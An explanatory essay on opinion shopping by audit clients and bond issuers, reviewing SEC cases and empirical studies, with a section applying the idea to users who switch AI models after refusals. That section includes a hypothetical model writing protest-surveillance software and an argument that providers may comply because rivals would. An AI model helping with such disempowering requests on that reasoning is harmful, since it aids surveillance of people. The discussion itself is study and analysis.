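# Opinion shopping in auditing, credit ratings and legal advice, and what it predicts for AI systems that refuse

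## What is opinion shopping, and what would be its counterpart among AI providers?

Opinion shopping is choosing or changing a professional adviser to get a more favourable opinion than the current or obvious adviser would give. The term comes from auditing, where a company selects and pays the firm that checks its accounts. Companies that sell bonds can also shop among credit rating agencies, and almost anyone can shop among lawyers. Similarly, when one company's AI model declines a request, the user can try another company's model.

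*The Accounting Function Under The Spotlight and Under Pressure* (1984), a speech by James Treadway, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a clear case from auditing. Two North Carolina savings and loan associations, which took deposits and financed home mortgages, had bought government-backed mortgage certificates. They had also sold Treasury bond futures, contracts meant to offset any change in the certificates' value. When interest rates fell sharply, the futures lost far more than the certificates gained. Both associations wanted to spread the net loss over later years by adding it to the recorded cost of the new certificates they were buying. Their auditors, consulted separately, both said the loss had to be recorded immediately. For one association, this was the difference between reporting a profit of $248,149 for 1982 and a loss of $1,934,940.

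Treadway (1983) noted in *Outline of Remarks to Peat, Marwick & Mitchell SEC Partners* that the dispute went up to the national level of the audit firms. The auditors did not change their position, so the associations dismissed them and hired A. M. Pullen & Co. Its partners had promised before being hired to support the deferral, and they knew that two other firms had lost the work for refusing. The new firm approved the accounts without reservation. Another commissioner, Peters (1985), said in *The Accounting Profession* that its accountants never asked why their predecessors had disagreed with the client, although professional standards required them to. The SEC made the associations correct their accounts. In June 1984 it censured three of the firm's partners and barred two of them for three years from auditing companies that file with the Commission. The partners neither admitted nor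 denied the allegations.

In 1988 the SEC defined opinion shopping as the search for an auditor who will support the accounting treatment a company wants for its own reporting aims, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) quotes this definition and notes that it is broader than the focus of most research on the subject, which has looked at companies trying to escape an unfavourable audit opinion. A company may also shop for permission to book a particular item in a particular way, as the two associations did.

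Under this definition, a client can be opinion shopping even if it stays with its present adviser. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) applies the term both to companies that switch auditors and to those that stay with an auditor they expect to be amenable. The definition also requires a motive, which outsiders can rarely see.

### What the professions sell

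A company's managers prepare its financial statements. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains in *CPA Audit Quality* (1989) that the auditor examines these statements on behalf of shareholders and creditors, then gives an opinion on whether they follow accepted accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, prescribes the forms this opinion can take. A clean opinion, which the PCAOB's *AS 3101* calls "unqualified", means that the statements present the company's affairs fairly in all material respects. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers the alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the statements "except for" some stated matter. An adverse opinion means that the statements do not present the company fairly. An auditor who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion.

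Managers have strong reasons to want a clean opinion. Rietberg (1988) explained in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* that the SEC had a policy of accepting only clean opinions from the companies it regulates. A qualified opinion also tends to lower the share price, and managers often own shares.

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's warning of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming year. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the auditor first weighs the signs of trouble, such as repeated losses or a defaulted loan, and then management's plans to deal with them. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph about it directly after the opinion, even if the accounts are fair. The standard says that readers should not take the absence of this paragraph as assurance that the company will last, but the GAO thought some did treat an unqualified report as a guarantee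 that it would.

Auditors of larger US public companies also give an opinion on whether the company has effective internal controls, which are safeguards against error and fraud in its financial reporting. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* reports that companies shop for these opinions too, and are more likely to do so where audit firms compete hard for clients.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. *SEC report on credit rating agencies* (Hamilton, 2011) describes two ways of paying for one. Under the subscriber-pays model, investors buy access to the agency's ratings. Under the issuer-pays model, the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Investors use ratings to decide what to buy. According to the newsletter Open Banker, big institutions' investment guidelines accept ratings only from certain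 agencies, chiefly S&P and Moody's, so a company selling bonds has less choice than the number of licensed agencies suggests.

A legal opinion is a lawyer's written view of how the law applies to a set of facts. A lender may want one from the borrower's lawyers, confirming that the loan contract is binding, before it releases the money. The lender is then a third party relying on the lawyers' opinion, much as a shareholder relies on the auditor's. In other cases the client relies on the opinion, as permission to act and as a defence if the act is later challenged. A taxpayer may want one to show that it took a disputed position in good faith, and a government official may want one before ordering something that a court could later find unlawful.

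Auditors, rating agencies and lawyers can all act as gatekeepers, meaning private parties who can block a client's misconduct by withholding approval or help the client needs. But the client usually chooses and pays the gatekeeper. When the PCAOB (2011) announced a consultation on auditor independence, it referred to "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor".

### Second opinions, shopping and catering

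Asking another professional is often sensible. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how many years a machine will last, and DeFond and colleagues accept that well-meaning managers and auditors can disagree about them. A company is seeking an honest second opinion if it asks another firm to find out who is right and would accept an unwelcome answer. Many changes of auditor have nothing to do with opinions. Rietberg reports that about 70% of the companies that changed in 1984 mentioned lower fees and better service, although he adds that companies can easily hide their real reasons.

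In opinion shopping, a client has already decided what answer it wants and looks for someone who will give it. Broadview Financial Corporation, a savings and loan holding company, had counted a $4 million fee from a land sale as revenue. The money came out of a loan that Broadview had made to finance the purchase, which it at first kept from its auditors. When they found out, they told Broadview to restate its accounts. According to Peters, Broadview then "shopped" four more of the eight largest accounting firms, and the search ended with a firm willing to adopt its treatment.

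Most cases are less blatant, because a shopper's first call to a second firm looks just like a request for a second opinion. Shopping can also succeed without a corrupt professional. DeFond and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the new auditors in their data knowingly allowed doubtful accounting or simply knew too little about a new client to object. Where competent auditors differ on a question, a client that asks enough of them will find the most lenient one, even if none of them changes their mind.

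Catering is when a professional loosens its own standard to win or keep clients who could go elsewhere. It can happen without any client leaving. Rietberg describes companies that use the fees they pay to pressure their existing auditor into giving a clean opinion. He also describes auditors who have received no threat but still feel pressed to approve the accounts, because they know other firms would. He thought this pressure was much more pervasive than actual switching, but he had no measurements to support that. Such measurements would be hard to get, because a count of auditor changes misses every concession that persuaded a client to stay.

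### The AI counterpart

A principal is the person or institution that gives an adviser or an AI system its instructions. An auditor's principal is in practice the company's management; an AI model's principal may be a single user, a business or a government department. A disempowering request is a request for help taking power or control away from other people, for example by mass surveillance of opponents. Refusal defection is when a principal switches to another AI provider or model because the first one refused.

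Suppose an official in an interior ministry asks an AI model to write software that will combine phone records with social media posts and list the people most likely to organise protests against the government. The model refuses. The official pastes the same request into a rival company's model, which writes the program. If every commercial provider refused, the official could still try an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter without the developer because its parameters have been published.

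Not every change of provider after a refusal is opinion shopping. A historian who asks a different model after one mistakenly refuses a question about the methods of a secret police force is much closer to a patient who sees a second doctor. Customers also leave AI providers over price or quality, as they leave auditors, so it is similarly hard to tell why they left. Rewording a request until the same model complies does not count as defection, because the provider keeps the customer and can still change its safeguards. The direct equivalent of catering is an AI provider relaxing its rules on what its models will do so as not to lose customers to a more permissive competitor.

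*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much defection is possible. It tested 24 models, half from US and half from Chinese developers, on the same 576 requests about power. A third were "self-empowerment" requests, in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and the models refused 3.1% of these. They refused 14.5% of "disempowerment" requests, in which somebody else loses power and the user gains none, and 23.6% of "power grabbing" requests, in which the user takes power from somebody else. The last two categories are both disempowering requests as defined above.

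The most lenient model refused about 1% of the requests about power, and the strictest refused about 35%. All the models received the same requests, so for at least a third of them, the strictest model must have refused while the most lenient one helped at least in part (the researchers did not count partial help as refusal). This gap measures the opportunity to shop between models. The researchers wrote the requests themselves and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and no real principal was trying to get around a refusal.

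The comparison with the professions has one large flaw, because auditors and rating agencies that refuse mostly withhold a signature that others rely on, whereas an AI system mostly withholds labour. The North Carolina associations could work out the deferred loss themselves, but they needed an independent firm to approve it. The official in the example wants a working program, and its later users will not care which model wrote it, so the official needs only another capable model, whatever its reputation. Lawyers can withhold either, since they sign opinions and draft the documents that carry out a scheme.

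Several AI developers train their models to refuse at least some disempowering requests. Whether this does any good depends largely on whether other providers meet the refused requests. If they do, the refusing provider loses a customer and protects nobody. A provider that expects this can also justify meeting the requests itself, on the grounds that the customer will get the program anyway and may as well get it from a company that cares about safety. Refusal looks better if a fair share of customers give up, lose months finding a substitute, or end up with a worse one.

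A refusal may also be useful as evidence, even when the principal finds help elsewhere. The two auditors in North Carolina lost their clients and did not stop the improper accounts from being issued. But the partners who took over the work knew about the refusals, and the SEC held that against them. It found that approving such accounts was improper under any circumstances and "especially egregious" when it came with a change of auditors.

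## Do companies that change auditors get better opinions?

The two North Carolina associations got the opinion they wanted by changing auditors. Early research on larger numbers of companies suggested that this rarely worked. Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of SEC-registered companies and found that they changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But the companies that switched did not systematically choose audit firms that issued fewer qualified opinions, and they did not tend to get more clean opinions afterwards. Krishnan (1994) also found that opinions did not generally improve after a switch.

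Most research since 2000 has reached the opposite conclusion, largely because Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, argued that the earlier studies had made the wrong comparison.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The early studies mostly compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first one. This assumes the old auditor would have given the same opinion again, but companies that change auditors are often getting weaker.

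Suppose that 100 companies all change auditors. Last year 50 of them had bad opinions. Business has since got worse, and this year 80 would have bad opinions if they had stayed with their old auditors. After switching, 55 do, so switching spared 25 companies a bad opinion. A researcher who compares the two years sees bad opinions rise from 50 to 55 and wrongly concludes that switching was useless. The right comparison is between 55 and 80, but nobody observes the 80, because the old auditors do not report on this year's accounts.

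Comparing companies that switched auditors with companies that stayed does not show whether switching gets a better opinion. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) uses US data for 2004 to 2012. Among companies with a going-concern opinion the year before, 84% of those that kept their auditor got another one, as did 82% of those that switched. Among companies whose previous opinion was clean, about 11% of those that switched received a going-concern opinion, against 5% of those that stayed. Either new auditors are stricter or the companies that switch are in worse shape, and we can't tell which from the raw figures.

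The early approach also overlooked companies that sounded out other firms, found none more lenient, and stayed.

### How Lennox's method works

Lennox first used the method on UK companies in 2000, then applied it to US companies in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002). The method has three steps.

The first is to model the opinion itself. Lennox counted going-concern opinions, qualified opinions, disclaimers and a few other warnings as unfavourable; most of them were going-concern opinions. The model estimates the chance of an unfavourable opinion for each company in each year:

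Chance of an unfavourable opinion = Φ(a + b × last year's opinion + c × finances + d × new auditor + e × new auditor × last year's opinion + f × new auditor × finances)

"Last year's opinion" is 1 if it was unfavourable and 0 if not, and "new auditor" is 1 if the company switched and 0 if it stayed. "Finances" stands for several measures, including profitability, debt, size and growth. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The last two terms allow new auditors to react differently from incumbents to the same facts. If d, e and f were all zero, new auditors and incumbents would treat companies alike, and companies could not get better opinions by switching.

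In the second step, the researcher uses the fitted equation to predict two probabilities for every company. P0 is its chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor, and P1 is its chance if it hires a new one. Each company made only one of these choices, so the other probability estimates its chance of an unfavourable opinion under the choice it didn't make.

The third step tests whether companies pick the more lenient option. A second equation predicts dismissals from the gap P0 − P1 and other factors that make a change of auditor more likely, such as rapid growth. If companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor when the gap is larger, Lennox concludes that they are shopping successfully. The average company in the invented example has a P0 of 80% and a P1 of 55%, so the method predicts that it will switch. A company with a P0 of 10% and a P1 of 15% should stay, and staying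 would also count as evidence of shopping.

### Dismissals in the late 1990s

Lennox's US data for 1996 to 1998 covered 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed its auditor. New auditors were somewhat stricter than incumbents with companies that had received a clean opinion the year before, and much more lenient with companies that had received an unfavourable one. Companies seem to have acted on this difference, since those with more to gain from a new auditor were more likely to dismiss the old one.

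Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals (17%) to opinion shopping. In these cases, the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion was on average 18 percentage points lower with the new auditor. In the other 686, it was nearly 2 points higher. Across all the dismissals, the average reduction was less than 2 points, which helps to explain why earlier researchers missed the opinion shopping.

The 17% is only a rough estimate of how many companies had this motive. Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever P0 was even slightly higher than P1, so the 142 may include companies that left over fees or poor service. To check for this, Lennox left out the 163 companies that gave a reason for the dismissal, most commonly lower fees, and the result hardly changed.

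The timing of the dismissals also points to shopping. The dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping came on average 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest. A company may wait until it is fairly sure what opinion its auditor will give, or may want to give the new auditor less time to find problems. Finding a lenient firm could also take a while.

Lennox then looked at audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's audit. Where a committee existed, it approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. Lennox concluded that the committees that did not approve shopping dismissals had objected to them, rather than taken no part in the decision, because committees met about as often in the shopping cases as in the others. Independent members, those without ties to management, were more likely to leave committees that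 disapproved of shopping. Company filings do not show whether they resigned in protest or management pushed them out. The data also do not show how often a committee stopped a dismissal, because companies reported the committee's view only when the dismissal went ahead.

### Going-concern opinions after 2004

Congress tightened auditing rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Among other things, the Act made independent audit committees responsible for hiring the auditor. This meant Lennox's results might no longer apply, and Choi and colleagues repeated the test on later data.

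The researchers classed 1,004 of 2,524 auditor changes (40%) as opinion shopping. Of these 1,004 companies, 83 went from a going-concern opinion to a clean one, compared with 16 of the 1,520 that switched for other reasons. These figures partly reflect how the researchers sorted the companies, since they counted a switch as shopping when their model predicted a more lenient opinion.

Their later article (2019) covered only distressed companies, meaning those with a loss or negative operating cash flow. According to the American Accounting Association, it included 11,628 company-years (each is one company observed for one year) and classed 57% of the companies as shoppers. Of the shoppers, 16% received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28% of the rest.

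The researchers counted a company as a shopper if its choice to switch or keep its auditor matched the pattern that made a going-concern opinion less likely. If every company had decided by tossing a coin, about half would have qualified, so the 57% is not the share of companies that went looking for a lenient auditor.

The companies' later outcomes are better evidence because they do not come from the model. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions beforehand, compared with 19% of the others. According to the abstract of *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion*, these missed warnings were concentrated among the shoppers that switched auditors. Shoppers that kept their auditor did not stand out. Later corrections to published accounts followed the same pattern.

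New auditors may also miss warnings innocently, because they know less about the company. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, studied UK companies from 1987 to 1994 and found that managers did switch auditors to avoid qualified reports. But switching also made audit reports less accurate, because of the new auditor's lack of knowledge.

Choi and colleagues' 2014 paper compares companies that switched auditors to shop for an opinion with companies that switched for other reasons, so both groups had new auditors. It separates two kinds of shopping, which it calls "switching for a different view" and "switching for impaired independence". In the first, the company honestly thinks its auditor is too pessimistic and finds one who agrees. In the second, it wants an auditor who will give in to pressure. Only the second kind should make the accounts themselves less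 reliable.

The researchers measured reliability mainly by discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and that ordinary business activity doesn't explain in a statistical model. They estimated these at 8.9% of assets for companies that switched auditors to shop for an opinion and 4.0% for other companies that switched. The shoppers were also more likely to correct their accounts later. This is hard to explain by the new auditor's ignorance alone, which suggests that impaired independence played a part in at least some cases.

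Shoppers also paid their new auditors 6% to 13% more, depending on the comparison. Choi and colleagues took this as a further sign of compromised independence, because an auditor has little reason to give in to a client without a reward. They rejected the idea that the higher fees paid for extra work, because the quality of the accounts had fallen. But the new auditors may simply have charged more for taking on risky clients, so the fees are weaker evidence of compromised independence than the accounts are.

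### Internal controls and accounting estimates

Going-concern opinions mostly involve companies in serious trouble. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, by Newton and colleagues, instead examines opinions on internal controls between 2005 and 2011. An auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds a "material weakness", a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts. A less severe "significant deficiency" does not require one. Distinguishing between the two takes judgement, so a company can look for an auditor who will classify its flaws as less severe.

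They combined Lennox's method with measures of audit firms' market shares in each metropolitan area and found that companies shop for these opinions, mostly where audit firms compete hard. Among companies that dismissed their auditor, shopping was more likely when the dismissal came in the third quarter of the financial year or later, consistent with Lennox's finding about timing. In highly competitive areas, late dismissals were more common and much more likely to coincide with shopping.

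When the researchers added a measure of going-concern shopping to the same model, it had no significant effect. This appears to conflict with Choi and colleagues' findings. Desai, Kidwell and colleagues (2024) offer a likely reason in *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping*. Newton and colleagues studied only companies whose existing auditor was one of the Big 4, the four largest audit firms. Desai and colleagues included clients of all audit firms between 2004 and 2015, and found that successful going-concern shopping did occur, more often in moves to smaller firms than in moves to the Big 4.

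A company may want more from a new auditor than a clean opinion. DeFond and colleagues examined changes in accounting estimates. For example, a company may decide that its machines will last longer than it had assumed, which spreads their cost over more years and raises this year's profit. They followed 1,528 companies that switched auditors at least once between 2004 and 2015, and read the notes in which the companies explained each change in estimate. They then selected the profit-raising changes that managers had made at their own discretion.

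Companies made such a change in 2.0% of company-years in the three years before switching auditors. The rate more than doubled in the three years after, rising by about 2.5 percentage points, but the changes were still uncommon. Companies that made them after a switch were more likely to correct an overstatement of profit later, and their shares did worse. The changes were also more frequent at companies that had disclosed a disagreement with their old auditor.

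This before-and-after comparison has some of the weakness that Lennox criticised. A company under pressure might both switch auditors and inflate its profits, and its old auditor might have let it do so. DeFond and colleagues ran two checks. Accounting changes that lowered profit or were forced by outside events, such as the settlement of a lawsuit, did not become more common after a switch. A comparison with companies that never switched gave similar results to the main test, although the researchers could not separate discretionary changes from forced ones at those companies. This evidence has the advantage that companies must report the exact effect of each change on profit, so researchers do not have to estimate it with a model.

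### Changing the partner instead of the firm

A client can also ask its audit firm to assign someone else. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, took its partner Carl Bass off the account under pressure from Enron's management, because he had questioned some of the company's accounting.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, studied how common opinion shopping is in China, where the partners in charge of an audit must sign the report. They applied Lennox's method to changes of partner within the same audit firm, using 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012. Companies did get better opinions this way, more often when they were important to the audit firm's income and less often when the audit firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The companies that succeeded had less reliable earnings.

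Chen and colleagues also checked the partners' records. When a company's opinion improved after a change of partner, the incoming partner had been much more willing to give clean opinions than the outgoing one. This supports the idea that the company benefited from a more lenient auditor, since an improvement in its finances would not explain the difference in the partners' records.

The result may not hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues chose China partly because investors there had weak legal protection and auditors ran little risk of being sued. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022) used the same method on Spanish companies in *Opinion-shopping*. They found that companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but saw no sign that changing partners worked.

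### Shopping for a more accurate opinion

Some researchers using Lennox's method have judged the companies much more favourably. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) found that US companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017 did avoid going-concern opinions by moving. But the successful ones were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices with few false alarms (going-concern opinions on companies that then survived). Their later earnings were more reliable than those of companies that had not shopped successfully. An earlier version, *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality*, found that the effect was stronger when companies moved to larger offices or to offices that specialised in their industry.

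If this is right, many of these companies were seeking an honest second opinion. A sound company has good reason to leave an office that raises too many false alarms, and a clean opinion is then the correct one. Changes of audit firm provide similar evidence. Ettredge and others (2011), cited by Newton and colleagues, found that companies with adverse opinions on their internal controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors, but tended to replace them with better ones. *Auditor changes and discretionary accruals* (1998), by DeFond and Subramanyam, found that companies' discretionary accruals lowered profit in their last year with the old auditor and had little effect in the first year with the new one. Its explanation was that some auditors insist on very cautious accounts for fear of lawsuits, and that managers leave in the hope of finding "a more reasonable successor". It could not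 rule out financial distress as the cause.

The studies of office changes show that an improved opinion is not enough to establish misconduct, since it also matters whether the accounts became more or less reliable afterwards. They do not refute the studies by Choi and colleagues or by Chen and colleagues. A company that changes offices keeps the same audit firm, which has its own reputation to protect, whereas many of the going-concern shoppers moved to smaller firms.

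### The opinion that nobody observes

All the studies that use Lennox's method depend on predicting the opinion a company would have received if it had chosen differently. The prediction is based on last year's opinion and figures in the accounts, but the auditor and the company know much more than that. Suppose a company has just won a large contract that does not yet show in its accounts. The model predicts a bad opinion from the old auditor, and the new auditor gives a clean one. Researchers using the method would attribute the clean opinion to the switch, even though the old auditor would have given one too. In the invented example, if the model predicted 80 bad opinions without switching but the true number was 60, then switching spared 5 companies, while the method would give an estimate of 25.

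The model could instead understate what companies gained by switching. If they switched because they knew of trouble that their accounts did not yet show, the model would predict fewer bad opinions than the old auditors would have given.

A company can also be counted as a shopper when its managers had another motive. Choi and colleagues' 2014 equation for explaining auditor changes does not include last year's opinion. Suppose managers are angry about a going-concern opinion and dismiss the auditor as punishment, without expecting a better opinion from anyone else. The company still counts as a shopper if the model happens to predict a more lenient successor.

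These weaknesses make the percentages uncertain, but they do not easily explain the inflated estimates, the later corrections or the records of the Chinese partners. Some companies probably do get more lenient treatment by changing auditors, but nobody knows precisely how many.

Part of this problem disappears with AI models, because a researcher can send the same request to two of them and see both answers, as PowerBench did.

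## Do bond issuers choose the agency with the highest rating?

Researchers who study auditors have to estimate the opinion a company would have received from another auditor. Credit ratings require less guesswork, because two or three agencies often publish ratings of the same bond. But researchers still can't see the ratings that an issuer (the company or bank selling the bond) asked about and then turned down.

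Mählmann, in *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?*, describes two ways issuers can shop for ratings. An agency may tell a company its likely rating before the company commits to the full process, or let it block a disappointing rating before release. Mählmann likens this to buying an option on a rating. The agency also has money at stake. In a 2008 passage quoted in Efing and Hau's *Structured Debt Ratings* (2015), the SEC noted that an agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a "breakup fee" for its analysis.

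### How honest ratings become inflated

In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed that shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's forecast of a security's value is right on average, but sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the issuer collects several forecasts and publishes only the highest, investors will mostly see forecasts that are too high.

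Agencies grade bonds on a scale that starts at AAA, and each step on it, such as the step from A to A−, is a notch. Take a bond that deserves exactly an A. Each agency makes an error that follows a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. The higher of two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in the long run, but two independent errors of this size lie about 1.13 notches apart on average, so the higher rating is about 0.56 notches too generous. The excess grows with the number of agencies the issuer tries:

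| Ratings obtained | Average excess of the best one, independent errors | Average excess, errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 notches | 0.28 notches |
| 3 | 0.85 notches | 0.42 notches |
| 5 | 1.16 notches | 0.58 notches |

The excess also grows in proportion to the size of the errors. If agencies typically err by two notches, the highest of three ratings is on average 1.7 notches too high. If they err by a tenth of a notch, issuers gain little by shopping. Issuers had been paying for their ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the financial crisis, so the conflict of interest alone could not explain why ratings had recently become inflated. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that securities had become harder to assess, so honest agencies disagreed more and issuers had more to gain from choosing between them.

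Issuers gain less from shopping when agencies' errors are correlated, as they tend to be when agencies rely on similar data and models. If any two agencies' errors have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which is one half when ρ is 0.75. If the correlation is perfect, issuers gain nothing from shopping, and a second rating gives investors no added protection.

Investors may correct for the selection. If they know that an issuer tried three agencies, they can mark the published rating down by 0.85 notches and pay the right price on average. But they usually know only how many ratings the issuer published. They can still subtract a typical amount, though this will be too much for issuers that asked only one agency and too little for those that asked five. Their correction also doesn't affect rules that use the published rating unadjusted, such as a limit on what a pension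 fund may buy.

Requiring two published ratings only partly removes the bias. If an issuer obtains three ratings and publishes the highest two, their average is 0.42 notches too high. The lower of the two is unbiased because it is the middle of the three, so investors do better to rely on it than on the average.

The same reasoning applies to AI models that refuse. Suppose that five models each mistakenly help with 10% of disempowering requests, and that their mistakes are independent. A user who tries all five will get help with 41% of the requests. If the models all make the same mistakes, the user will get help with only 10%.

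### Single ratings on mortgage securities

The best-known tests concern structured finance, in which a bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the payments, divided into slices called tranches. The junior tranches take losses first, so the senior ones can get high ratings even if the loans are risky. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

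If issuers shop for ratings, a tranche with only one rating is the most likely to have a hand-picked one. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, tested this on 30,499 tranches by comparing their first ratings with those of January 2008. In the raw figures, 12.8% of tranches with one rating had been downgraded, compared with 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three, which is the opposite of what shopping would predict. But securities that were harder to evaluate may have needed more ratings. After adjusting for the year of issue and the type of security, they found that tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Among tranches first rated AAA, the difference was 13.8 points, although another version of the test gave 7.7 points, which could be due to chance.

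About 70% of the single ratings came from S&P. Its model for securities backed by corporate debt had assumed that defaults in one industry were unrelated to defaults in another, which made pools of loans look safer than they were. When S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and only S&P had rated 14 of those deals. An analyst at the bank Nomura thought this was probably a sign of shopping. The pattern suggests that issuers knew which model was lenient and went to the agency that used it, which could happen without S&P favouring any issuer.

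Still, selection of this kind can explain only a small part of the collapse. Over 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, and these made up about 95% of the downgraded tranches. The three big agencies' ratings also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, and S&P and Moody's gave the same rating to 70% of the tranches both had rated. Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together in a bad economy. All the agencies used such models, so asking another one would not have exposed the mistake.

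But the close agreement may partly result from shopping. If an issuer drops an agency that plans to give a low rating, the disagreement never enters the data. Benmelech and Dlugosz add that an issuer could threaten to publish only one rating and so push both agencies towards leniency, which would be catering.

### Choosing agencies for corporate bonds

The Nomura analysts thought that shopping was common for securitised loans but rare for corporate bonds, which are easier to assess. However, two studies found that issuers of corporate bonds also shopped for ratings.

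In *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, Kronlund estimated how far each agency leaned for or against a given company when rating its bonds. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that leaned in the company's favour, and the pattern was strongest among bonds with a single rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Both effects were stronger for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. Bonds with upward-biased ratings also had more downgrades and defaults.

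Mählmann studied whether bond issuers chose to get a third rating from Fitch. Moody's and S&P rated all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer asked, so a company could not easily avoid either. Fitch, the third-largest agency, had long rated bonds only on request. Of 15,709 US issuers with ratings from both Moody's and S&P between 1999 and 2004, 3,268 also had one from Fitch.

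Fitch's ratings were higher on average. In a 1995 letter to issuers, Fitch said its ratings only appeared more generous because it had been rating companies at their own request. Mählmann's results partly support this explanation. Issuers were more likely to add a Fitch rating when a statistical model predicted it would be favourable, and when they had more to gain from it.

Bank regulation could supply such a gain. Under the Basel II rules on bank capital, a bank whose borrower has two ratings must use the worse one, but if the borrower has three, the bank can use the second best. A third rating can therefore lower the bank's capital requirement but never raise it. In Mählmann's example, a company has an A from S&P and the equivalent of a BBB+ from Moody's. A high enough rating from Fitch would halve the capital a bank must hold against a loan to this company.

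Mählmann also asked whether these issuers were correcting a mistake by Moody's and S&P or taking advantage of a lenient third agency. Within the same Fitch rating class, companies that had obtained a Fitch rating were more likely to default than companies whose Fitch rating the model had to predict. Mählmann concluded that Fitch had lowered its standards for selected issuers. But an honest agency could produce the same pattern. If companies publish a Fitch rating only when it helps them, the published ratings will include more errors in their favour, and more of these companies will default than their ratings imply.

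### Large clients and the prices investors pay

Some issuers bring an agency far more business than others, and Efing and Hau tested whether agencies gave these issuers better ratings. They used 1,404 pairs, each matching an agency with a mortgage-backed or other asset-backed deal from 1999 to 2011. For each pair, they calculated how much securitisation business the deal's issuer gave that agency in a year. Over the whole period, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same amount.

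Efing and Hau then converted each deal's ratings into a single number, the interest premium that investors usually demanded on tranches with those ratings, so a lower number means better ratings. When an issuer and an agency did one standard deviation more business together, the number was lower by 41% of the sample average. This result controls for late payments on the underlying loans, reserves and guarantees, and lasting differences between issuers. The advantage was larger in complex deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

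They interpret this as agencies doing favours for valuable clients. Some of it might be shopping instead, because an issuer that gave more work to whichever agency rated its deals highest would produce the same pattern. Either way, the ratings depended on more than the quality of the loans.

Investors seem to have noticed at least some of this. Efing and Hau report that He, Qian and Strahan (2011, 2012) found higher yields on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share, as if buyers wanted compensation for ratings they did not fully trust. Kronlund found that buyers of corporate bonds demanded higher yields where ratings were biased upwards.

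In Europe, by contrast, Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink (2017) found in *Exploring rating shopping for european triple a senior structured finance securities* that investors demanded a premium for more ratings on AAA senior mortgage-backed securities before 2007. Investors worried about shopping should instead charge more when a security has fewer than three ratings, since an unfavourable one may be missing.

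The reason may be that issuers sought more ratings for securities that investors considered complex. An extra AAA would then have been a sign of complexity. Similarly, the tranches with three ratings in the American data did worst before adjustment. Fabozzi and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that these investors priced in shopping. It is weaker evidence on whether issuers shopped, because investors can fail to charge for a real risk, and many buyers of AAA mortgage securities before 2007 misjudged them.

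### Private letter ratings

The current dispute is about private letter ratings, which an agency shows to the party that paid for them and sometimes to selected investors, but not to the market. US life insurers hold many bonds with such ratings. State regulators use a bond's rating to set how much capital an insurer must hold against it, and a private rating counts as much as a public one.

In 2021 regulators made this capital charge much more sensitive to small differences in rating. Previously, AAA and A− bonds both carried a basic charge of 0.39% of the bond's value. The new charges were 0.16% for AAA and 1.02% for A−, so a slightly better rating could now save an insurer money. Insurers therefore benefit from high ratings, whereas the usual account of ratings shopping assumes that issuers want high ratings and investors want accurate ones. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows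 Best*, note that earlier researchers had found ratings paid for by investors to be more cautious than those paid for by issuers.

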